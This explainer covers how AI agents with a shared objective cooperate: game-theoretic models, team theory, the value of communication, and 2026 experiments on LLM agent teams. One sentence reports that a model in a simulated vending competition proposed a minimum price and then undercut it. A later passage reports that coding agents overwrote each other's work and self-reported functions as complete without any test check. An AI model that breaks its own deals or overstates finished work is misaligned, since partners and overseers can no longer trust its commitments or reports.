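# Cooperation among AI agents that share an objective: when acting together pays and when different beliefs prevent it

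## What does it mean for AI agents to share an objective?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may be a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and can follow instructions and operate software. A multi-agent system contains several agents, and what each one achieves depends on what the others do. Agents share an objective when they all pursue the same outcome, so none can gain at another's expense. Cooperation is often difficult even then. Agents with the same goal can duplicate or undo each other's work, and a team can do worse than one of its members would have done alone, because its members have different beliefs about the world or one another.

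Such teams are already in use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding tools such as Cursor, in which agents running on different companies' models write code together.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, classifies situations by how far the participants' goals agree. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online curriculum, distinguishes fully cooperative, fully competitive, and mixed-motive situations, where interests partly overlap. The foundation concentrates on mixed motives, partly because it expects commercial incentives to drive work on the fully cooperative case. It may be right about the incentives, but fully cooperative problems can still be difficult.

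### Payoffs, actions and beliefs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. The payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how much the player wants that result. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a common-payoff game as one in which all players always receive the same payoff: uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for every combination of actions a and every pair of players i and j. In its example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise, so they care only about choosing the same side.

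"Both keep left" is a joint action, meaning a combination of actions, one per agent, chosen as a single plan. A driver who swerves left without the other's agreement takes a unilateral action. The payoff depends on what both drivers do, so neither can guarantee a payoff of 1 alone.

When agents are unsure about the state of the world, they also need beliefs. A belief is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world, and a prior is the set it held before seeing the evidence in question. To compare plans, an agent calculates each plan's expected payoff by multiplying the plan's payoff in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the results.

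A world model includes beliefs about the state and about how the world responds to actions, which in a team includes what the other agents will do. Hayler and colleagues recorded a case in which two agents predicted each other wrongly. In their game, one player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell her partner Bob, who must guess the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, settled on "light on" for cat, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean dog. Both had read the same rules and stood to gain the same reward, but each was wrong about what the other would do.

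*CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled experiments with LLM agents, suggests that this is a general weakness, though the differences it measured are small. In three of its four tasks, the agents agreed most about the state of the task and least about what their partner intended. The gap was 0.056 points of alignment in a task where the agents held private information and 0.004 in a trading game where they could see each other's moves.

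### Two robots and two exits

For example, two robots must leave a building with an East exit and a West exit. Exactly one exit is passable, and the robots don't know which. They choose at the same moment and cannot change their choices. Each robot gets 10 if both go to the passable exit, 0 if both go to the blocked one, and a fixed amount s if they split up. The amount s is the same whichever exit is open, because exactly one robot will be at the open exit either way.

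Suppose both robots believe that East is passable with probability 0.6, and s = 1.

| Joint action | Payoff if East is passable | Payoff if West is passable | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go East | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Both go West | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Split up | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given what the robots know, the best joint action is for both to go East, even though this leaves them at a blocked door in four cases out of ten.

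More generally, if p is the probability that East is passable, going East together is worth 10p, going West together is worth 10(1 − p), and splitting is worth s. At least one exit always has a probability of 0.5 or more of being passable, so going to the better exit together is worth at least 5. Splitting is therefore never the best plan when s is below 5, and at p = 0.6 it is best only when s is above 6.

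Agents that share an objective must have the same preferences over gambles as well as certain results. Suppose one robot in the example scores the three results 10, 1 and 0, and another scores them 10, 7 and 0. Both rank escaping together first, splitting up second and the blocked door last. Yet at p = 0.6 the first robot prefers to go East together, for an expected payoff of 6, while the second prefers to split up, for 7. The units don't matter, because, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain, multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves its preferences unchanged. A robot that scored the results 100, 10 and 0 would have the same objective as the first robot.

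Chu and Halpern, in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, study the class of one-shot problems that includes the two exits. Their model has a set of possible worlds, one probability distribution over them, and an observation for each agent in each world. A strategy tells an agent what to do for each observation it might make. When the agents share the same payoffs, each joint strategy has a single expected value, so joint strategies can be ranked from worst to best. The best one needs no randomising and is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone, though there may be other equilibria. The model assumes that all the agents use the same probabilities and that the game is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chu and Halpern prove that even under these assumptions,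 with only two agents who move once each, finding the best joint strategy is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

### When the task takes many steps

Most team tasks go on for longer than one move, and the agents learn different things along the way. The usual model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set out. One of their motivating cases is a pair of robots pushing a box, for whom every moment spent communicating is a moment not spent pushing. The model has these parts:

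- A set of states, the ways the world can be at a given moment. For the two robots these are "East passable" and "West passable", together with the robots' positions if they have to walk to the exits.
- Joint actions. At each step every agent picks an action, and the combination determines how likely each next state is. For two agents this is written P(s′ | s, a¹, a²), the probability of moving to state s′ from state s. "Markov" means that only the present state and the joint action matter here, and not how the world got there.
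- Private observations. After each step each agent receives its own observation, such as smoke in its own corridor, and doesn't see what the others receive.
- One reward, R(s, a¹, a²), a single number for the whole team. The aim is to make the expected total over all the steps as large as possible.

A solution gives each agent a local policy, a rule that picks its next action from the history of its own observations. Together, the local policies form the joint policy. Planners can compute these policies centrally before the task begins, but each agent then acts on its own. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) explains that a single reward gives the robots reason to cooperate, but they act separately because each has only a local view.

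Planning is much harder when each agent must act on its own observations. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and exact methods will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a single agent with the same partial view. A team has to decide what every member, rather than just one agent, will do after each history that member might observe, and the value of each choice depends on what the others will do after histories that member cannot see.

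The model also includes an initial belief, which *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) lists among its defining parts. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs*, state that all the agents know this belief. The standard model therefore assumes a common prior. The agents start from the same probabilities, and their beliefs come to differ only through what they observe.

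Researchers now model teams of LLMs the same way. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) treats each agent's prompt as its private observation and its reply as its action. The environment combines the replies into a joint action, which receives one joint reward.

### Goals that only look the same

In a mathematical model, the modeller writes down the reward as a function. In practice, an LLM agent usually has only an instruction, and two agents with the same instruction may not have the same payoffs.

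One reason is that instructions leave things out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. In their running example, the owner of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the owner asked will charge customers twice. Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks in which an agent could discover every missing requirement from the project itself. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. These tests used single agents, but missing requirements can also divide a team. If one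 agent works out that each order must be charged only once and its partner does not, the two are pursuing different objectives under the same prompt.

Agents can also receive the same instruction and have different objectives. If two rival shopkeepers are each told to "maximise your own profit", each has a different profit to maximise. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the safety-testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, each with its own balance to look after. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

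Agents whose payoffs are nearly the same can also end up with a bad outcome. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents who provide a service together, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower number, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves its partner with 6. The partner then does better by dropping to 5, for a payoff of 9. They keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the game's only equilibrium and gives the worst possible service. The two payoffs are never more than 4 apart, and adding more quality levels can bring them as close to perfect alignment as one likes, but the only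 equilibrium is still the lowest quality.

The example is a version of a known puzzle, the Traveler's Dilemma, in which LLM agents also tend not to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a small version with four prices, where full cooperation gives each player 5 points and the equilibrium gives 2. The models averaged 2.19. Each was told to maximise its own points, so the low score is weak evidence of how they would behave if they shared a single payoff. It does show that giving agents identically worded objectives does little to make them cooperate.

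### Different evidence and different priors

Agents with identical payoffs can still disagree about what to do, and the source of the disagreement matters. For example, two agents might inspect a pump, and one might think it is faulty with probability 0.75 while the other thinks the probability is 0.25.

The two agents may have reached different beliefs because they saw different evidence. Suppose both started at even odds that the pump was faulty. One agent then took a reading that is three times as likely from a faulty pump as from a sound one, which moved its odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The other took an independent reading that is three times as likely from a sound pump, and moved to 0.25. If they exchange readings and each trusts the other's, the readings cancel out and both agents return to 0.5, so they now agree, though they may not have learned much about the pump.

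The agents may instead have started from different priors. Suppose one began with even odds of a fault and the other with odds of 1 to 9, and both saw the same reading, which favours a fault by three to one. Their odds become 3 to 1 and 3 to 9, which again gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but this time they have no readings left to exchange. Two more shared readings of the same kind would bring them to about 0.96 and 0.75, so both would call the pump faulty, but a team that has to act now needs a way to choose while its members still disagree.

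Research on robot teams mostly deals with agents whose beliefs differ because they have seen different evidence. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman give the example of two agents looking for fires on a grid. Each has checked its own cell and found it empty, but hasn't told the other. Each is therefore most uncertain about its partner's cell, so both plan to swap places. They agree on a joint action, but it is the wrong one. If they had shared their observations, they would have seen that a third cell was the one worth checking. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman mention in a footnote that some kinds of belief can differ even when they rest on the same data, but they leave that case aside.

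## When is a joint plan worth more than separate action?

The two agents looking for fires would have chosen better if they had told each other what they had seen. But sending messages takes time that an agent might otherwise spend on the task. Whether a message is worth that time depends mostly on how much one agent's best action depends on what another knows.

Team theory, a branch of economics, deals with this question. Jacob Marschak set out an early version in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and he and Roy Radner developed it in a 1972 book. In this theory, a team is a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. The theory covers which rule each member should follow, given what it can observe, and how much the team would gain if its members could observe more or share what they know. Marschak wanted to count the cost of information, whereas economists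 usually assumed that messages would pass back and forth until everyone knew enough to make the best decision. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972), for example, compares two kinds of message, prices and demands, for a team that must divide up its resources before the exchange of messages is finished.

*Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination* (Hager and Durrant-Whyte, 1986) applies team theory to robots by treating each sensor as a member of a team. An information structure determines what each member observes, and each member's decision function turns its observation into an action. A team utility assigns a single value to each combination of the state of the world and all the members' actions. In a static team, what a member observes depends only on the state of the world. In a dynamic team, it can also depend on what other members have already done, as when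 one robot sees that its partner has moved a box. Hager and Durrant-Whyte note that in the strictest form of the theory, a member's personal loss isn't defined.

### What a message is worth

The two-exit example shows that an observation can be worth little to a team if only one member has it. When East had a 0.6 probability of being passable and splitting up had a payoff of 1, the robots' best plan was to go East together, for an expected payoff of 6.

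Now suppose one robot has a sensor that shows it which exit is passable, but no radio. Its partner still does best to go East. If East is passable, the robot with the sensor goes East too and the team gets 10. If West is passable, it goes West alone and the team gets 1 instead of 0. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so the sensor adds only 0.4. With a radio, both robots go to the right exit every time and the team gets 10. The message therefore adds 3.6, nine times what the sensor adds alone, and the team should send it if doing so reduces the payoff by less than that.

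Most tasks allow more than two choices, and team theorists often use a payoff that is a quadratic function of the actions and the state of the world. Kriebel (1968), in *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions*, used such teams to study the value of information within organisations. The simplest case has two agents. Suppose they control the heaters in two adjoining rooms. Agent 1 changes its heater's setting by a₁ and agent 2 changes its own by a₂, where a negative number means turning the heater down. Each room's need for more or less heat is m₁ or m₂, and each agent can see only its own. The team's payoff is:

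2(m₁a₁ + m₂a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

The first term rewards each agent for moving in the direction its room needs, and the squared terms penalize large changes. The last term is the interaction between the two actions, with strength q. We need q to be strictly between −1 and 1, because otherwise the team could raise its payoff without limit by making ever larger changes. When q is positive, turning up both heaters is partly wasteful, since heat leaks through the wall. The needs m₁ and m₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance v, and both agents know all this.

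In the first case, the agents can't talk. Setting the derivative of the expected payoff to zero gives agent 1's best choice, a₁ = m₁ − q × (the a₂ it expects). Agent 1 knows only that m₂ averages zero, so it expects a₂ to average zero too and chooses a₁ = m₁. Agent 2 likewise chooses a₂ = m₂. The payoff is then m₁² + m₂² − 2q·m₁m₂. The first two terms average v each and the last averages zero, so acting on private information is worth 2v on average.

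If the agents tell each other what they see, each can adjust to the other's actual action. The two conditions become a₁ = m₁ − q·a₂ and a₂ = m₂ − q·a₁. Solving them gives a₁ = (m₁ − q·m₂)/(1 − q²), with the matching expression for a₂. The payoff is (m₁² + m₂² − 2q·m₁m₂)/(1 − q²), which averages 2v/(1 − q²). Sharing information therefore raises the team's average payoff by 2v·q²/(1 − q²).

For example, suppose q = 0.5 and each need is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so v = 1. Two cases are enough, equal needs and opposite needs, because reversing both signs only reverses the direction of the actions.

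| Needs (m₁, m₂) | Actions without talking | Payoff | Actions after talking | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 3 | 2 and −2 | 4 |
| Average | | 2 | | 2.67 |

The agents who have talked each hold back a little when both rooms are cold. When one room is cold and the other hot, they make larger changes than either would have risked alone. The gain from talking is 0.67 in this example, and it grows quickly as the interaction gets stronger, from zero at q = 0 to 0.08 at q = 0.2 and 3.56 at q = 0.8. Because the formula depends on q only through q², communication is valuable whether the interaction is positive or negative.

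If talking reduces the team's payoff by c, the team should talk when 2v·q²/(1 − q²) is greater than c. With v = 1 and c = 0.5, this holds when q is above about 0.45 or below about −0.45. The team can reduce the loss from talking by having only agent 1 send a message. It then gets exactly half of the full gain, provided agent 1 can rely on agent 2 to receive the message. Agent 1 acts more boldly in this case, choosing m₁/(1 − q²), because it knows that agent 2 will adjust. If agent 1 can't count on this and keeps to a₁ = m₁, the gain at q = 0.8 and v = 1 falls from 1.78 to 0.64, even though agent 2 has received the same message.

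A message is also worth less when the agents already see similar things. Suppose the two needs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Each agent can then guess a good deal about the other room from its own. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites an early result of Radner's that in such cases the team can do no better than a linear rule, in which each agent multiplies what it sees by a constant. At q = 0.5 and v = 1, the team gets 1.43 with the best constant and no communication, and 1.6 with communication. The gain is 0.17, about a quarter of the gain with independent needs.

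With more agents, a team also has to decide who should talk to whom. *Communication and Influence* extends the normal-quadratic model to any number of agents who must spend resources to communicate, and relates each agent's influence to a measure of network position that also appears in Google's PageRank. All these calculations assume that the agents agree on how their actions interact. If one agent thinks the wall leaks heat and the other thinks it doesn't, exchanging readings of the two rooms won't be enough to coordinate their actions.

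### Complementary, substitutable and independent tasks

The sign of q doesn't affect the value of talking in this model, but it does affect what goes wrong when agents don't talk. q is negative when tasks are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, when two robots carry a table, raising one end helps little unless the other end rises too. If q = −0.5 and each robot sees a reason to lift by 1, each lifts by only 1 without talking. If they talk, each learns that the other will lift too, and both lift by 2.

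Tasks are substitutable when doing more of one makes the other less valuable, as with the heaters. If two agents search the same cell for fire, one of the searches is mostly wasted. When tasks are substitutable, agents who don't communicate tend to duplicate each other's effort.

Agents gain nothing by discussing independent tasks, which have q = 0, but a second agent may still be very useful for doing them. In the heater model, one agent working alone, with the other heater left at its usual setting, earns v on average. A second agent that looks after only its own room brings the total to 2v, whatever the value of q. Communication adds to this total only if the rooms interact. A team that holds many meetings about independent tasks has probably made the easy mistake of confusing the benefit of having more agents with the benefit of coordinating them.

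In software, a function and another function that calls it are complementary, two versions of the same function are substitutes, and functions that never use one another are independent.

### Why finding the best plan is so hard

The heater problem is unusual in having a simple solution. Chu and Halpern showed that even one-step team problems are hard in general. Tasks with many steps are harder still, since Bernstein and colleagues showed that planning for them is NEXP-complete (complete for nondeterministic exponential time).

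Finding the best joint plan is difficult because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and receive one of two observations after every step. Over three steps, an agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories of observations, which allows 2⁷ = 128 policies for each agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps, there are 31 histories, so each agent has about 2.1 billion policies and the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Good algorithms don't check every pair, but none can be fast on every problem.

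A single agent with a partial view faces just as many histories, but it can sum up everything it has seen in one belief and plan from that. A member of a team also has to allow for what the others may have seen, since that determines what they will do. This difference would disappear if agents could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, because one planner could then direct them all. Communication can therefore improve the agents' actions and also make planning easier, a benefit that the heater formula leaves out. However, LLM agents must read each message, which uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

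The NEXP result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good plans for particular teams. But it is a reason not to expect a group of agents, however capable each one is, to find the best joint plan for an arbitrary task. Designers can often avoid the problem by dividing the task so that the agents need little of each other's information. Most of the benefit of a team is then speed.

### How much faster can a team be?

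Some parts of a task have to wait for others, and this limits how much time a team can save. Gene Amdahl described the limit for computers in 1967. If N workers share the part of a job that they can do in parallel, and that part is a fraction f of the whole, the job goes faster by a factor of:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

A job might take one agent 100 minutes, with 90 minutes of the work divisible among several agents. Five agents need 10 + 90/5 = 28 minutes, so the speedup is 3.57. The job takes at least 10 minutes however many agents share it, so the speedup can't exceed 10. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* points out that the law holds for any partly parallel activity, including activities that don't involve computers.

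| Share of the job that agents can do in parallel | Two agents | Five agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

These figures are upper limits because the formula omits the time agents spend coordinating. Suppose each pair of agents adds coordination time equal to 2% of the time one agent would need for the whole job. Five agents form ten pairs, which adds 20%. On the job that is 90% parallel, the speedup then peaks at 2.25 with four agents and falls to 2.08 with five. On the job that is 20% parallel, five agents take longer than one, with a speedup of 0.96.

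### Teams of one to five coding agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM teams obey these limits. It appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. The figures below come from the preprint.

Mieczkowski and colleagues had teams of one to five agents write 20 short Python functions, each in its own file and with tests ready to run. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The functions made up a mathematics library, a program for analysing sales data or a library for drawing graphics. The researchers also varied how much the functions depended on one another. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain, with the second needing the first, and the other 18 were independent. The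 mixed version had a chain of ten, and the highly serial version a chain of 16. These correspond to the 90%, 50% and 20% in the table above. They ran every combination five times.

In the first experiment, a program assigned all the functions before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents saw the same list of tasks but had to claim them while messaging their teammates. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speedup as the time one agent took divided by the time the team took, so a value below 1 means the team was slower than one agent.

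The preassigned teams had a median speedup of 1.36, while the self-organised teams had a median of 0.88, meaning that a typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than a single agent. Preassigned teams were faster with all three models. Highly parallel tasks generally gained most from extra agents, as Amdahl's law predicts, though the results varied with the model. Even on those tasks, the measured speedup of 2.19 was significantly below the theoretical ceiling. The two medians pool tasks with very different ceilings, so neither can be used to predict the speedup on a particular job.

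Much of the difference came from agents interfering with each other. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's work without noticing. They also replaced files that teammates had finished in earlier rounds, or started on functions before the ones they needed were ready. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task, a function that formats a number for a drawing. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for preassigned teams.

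Self-organised teams also sent many more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing. The number of possible lines of communication grows roughly with the square of the number of agents if everyone talks to everyone, but only in proportion to the number of agents if they all go through a coordinator. In one mixed task, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of them came from an idle agent that offered help or congratulated its teammate on each finished function. In another run, a Claude agent sent the same message, that it was still blocked, 13 rounds in a row.

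The heater model suggests why assigning the work in advance helped so much. When one agent has a whole chain and the others have only independent functions, almost no interaction remains between the agents, so they lose little by acting separately. The program reduced the need to communicate, which is often easier than communicating well, but this was possible only because Mieczkowski and colleagues had specified every dependency beforehand. The study didn't test a human or LLM leader who had to discover the dependencies along the way, and such a leader might do considerably worse.

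A fixed plan also left teams more exposed to slow members. In preassigned teams, the slowest agent in a round finished a median of 2.64 seconds behind its teammates' average. The median was 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams, where a free agent could pick up unfinished work. This smaller delay didn't make up for the conflicts in self-organised teams, at least on tasks this short.

On highly serial tasks, preassigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speedup did not. These teams would often be a bad choice for a user who cares about cost as well as time, even where they finish first.

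The times in this comparison may include some faulty work, because the agents themselves reported when a function was complete and the system didn't check that it passed its tests. Mieczkowski and colleagues also reran any attempt that hit the limit on rounds, up to twice, and excluded those that still failed. All 91 reruns were in self-organised teams, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. Discarding the slowest attempts makes self-organisation look better than it was, so the true gap is probably wider than 1.36 against 0.88.

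The agents in these teams were also new to working together, which may matter more than the lack of a leader. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) found that self-organising teams that had learned strategies from earlier collaborations beat their strongest member, even when that member had the same computing budget as the team. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 13 points from choosing a team structure that suited the task, while keeping the same ten agents.

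## How much do teams of AI agents gain over a single agent?

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how quickly teams finished work that one agent could also do. A team might instead solve problems that a single agent cannot, or make mistakes that a single agent would avoid. Experiments between December 2025 and November 2026 found both effects. In one experiment, five agents working together did as well as 33 working separately. In another, teams lost more than half of a single agent's successes at the same budget.

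### What to compare a team with

A team of five agents usually uses more computing than a single agent, and that alone can make it more successful. Suppose one agent solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and a program can check whether a solution is right. Five agents that never communicate will produce at least one right solution 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If five agents that do communicate succeed 60% of the time, they do three times as well as one agent but worse than five working separately.

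Researchers compare a team with one agent on an ordinary computing budget, one agent with the whole team's budget, or the best result from as many separate agents as the team has members. The first comparison can't show whether a gain came from cooperation or from the extra computing.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to outperform a team when budgets are equal. The members of a team write their messages to each other on the basis of material that a single agent could read in full. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that these messages can't contain more information about the right answer than the material does. An agent that has all the material could write the same messages to itself and answer from them, so its lowest possible error rate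 is no higher than the team's.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models. Each team had the same budget of thinking tokens (tokens for intermediate reasoning) as the single agent. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. Its lead was often small. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design averaged 38.0%.

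The argument assumes that one agent has all the relevant information and uses it well. Models often overlook details in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens. The theorem also treats the information as fixed. If agents gather new evidence as they work, by running experiments or exploring, a team may find information that a single agent would not.

### Teams that share discoveries

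Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, studied tasks of this exploratory kind. One was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking video games whose rules, goal and controls the player has to work out by playing. An agent solves a game by clearing all of its six to ten levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Team members had identical instructions and no leader, and shared a folder where they logged findings, failures and scores. Each agent was prompted to try a different approach from its teammates, and to adopt a teammate's approach only if the results were clearly better.

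| Number of agents | Solve rate, separate agents | Solve rate, communicating team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The solve rate is the share of trials in which at least one agent finished the game, averaged over 25 games. A team matched the solve rate of at least four times as many agents working separately.

Every agent had the same budget of moves, whether or not it was in a team. Teams wrote nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents, but this doesn't explain the gain, since the groups of 13 and 33 separate agents needed 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched. On two of the games, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, the same total as a team of five. On one of them, SB26, the team succeeded in 15% of trials and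 the single agent never did.

Most of the gain came from two games, which accounted for 33 of the five-agent teams' 40 successes in 500 attempts. One was LP85, which teams solved in 13 of 20 attempts and single agents never solved in 64. No five-agent team solved any of 21 other games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve these games easily, so the result is about what communication adds for a model near the limit of its ability.

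Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of work that happens in stages. Suppose agent A would need 1 hour for the first stage of a problem and 5 for the second, while agent B would need 4 and 1. Working separately, A finishes after 6 hours and B after 5. If A shares its result as soon as it completes the first stage, B can take over, and they finish after 1 + 1 = 2 hours. More generally, if agent i would need time Xᵢⱼ for stage j, the two finishing times are:

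separate agents: minimum over i of (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ)

team: (minimum over i of Xᵢ₁) + … + (minimum over i of Xᵢₘ)

The team is never slower in this model, and with a single stage the two times are equal. The model assumes that agents can share their progress without overhead and that they keep searching in different directions after sharing it. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, k agents finish on average k times as fast as one. But if the agents form g groups and everyone within a group searches the same way, they finish only g times as fast.

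Something similar happened in a packing problem, where agents wrote a program to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed putting each piece where it touched as many others as possible, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to compare every orientation of a piece. A third agent then counted contact with the walls as well. With the same total agent-hours, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894. These are the best runs from each group, so they don't show how a typical team would do.

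### Two much larger teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the company, which develops the Claude models, gave 45 agents the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could use a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

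With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the team found about 13 times as many vulnerabilities in total but about 3 times as many per token. The independent agents were also told to look in each project's core directories, while about half of the team's findings were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considered the two groups' cost per finding comparable.

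Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done just as well, but Anthropic didn't test this. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. The independent agents found 9 others that the team's much larger search missed, so a software maintainer would have good reason to run both.

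*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic had published the first complete formal proof of the theorem in September 2026, also written by a team. Neither run had a single-agent baseline, so the two runs only allow a comparison between teams.

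| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Direction | A researcher | One lead agent |
| Shared record | Task graph | Database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | One-third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |

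Both teams needed a shared record of the work. In the first attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that agents have split it into. Any agent could split a statement further or use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so many agents could work at once without editing the same one. The November team's lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers, and the agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

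The November team was about nine times as fast, but it's hard to tell how much of the speedup came from its size. It also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the earlier project had proved.

### Small gains at a high price

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) found much smaller gains on more ordinary software projects. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked alone or led a team with up to five helpers at a time, at medium or maximum reasoning effort. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed.

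| Model and effort | Score: alone / team | Cost per application: alone / team | Median minutes: alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

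Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, mostly because helpers reread the specification and their own working notes at every step. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). It remains significant after correcting for four comparisons, although Vals AI ran each setup only once.

A user could also spend the extra money on more reasoning by one agent. Sol alone at maximum effort scored 4.1 points more than its medium-effort team, but cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. Teams led by Opus were slower than Opus alone. Opus usually wrote a description of how the parts would fit together and then started helpers in successive batches, whereas Sol started several helpers within the first few minutes.

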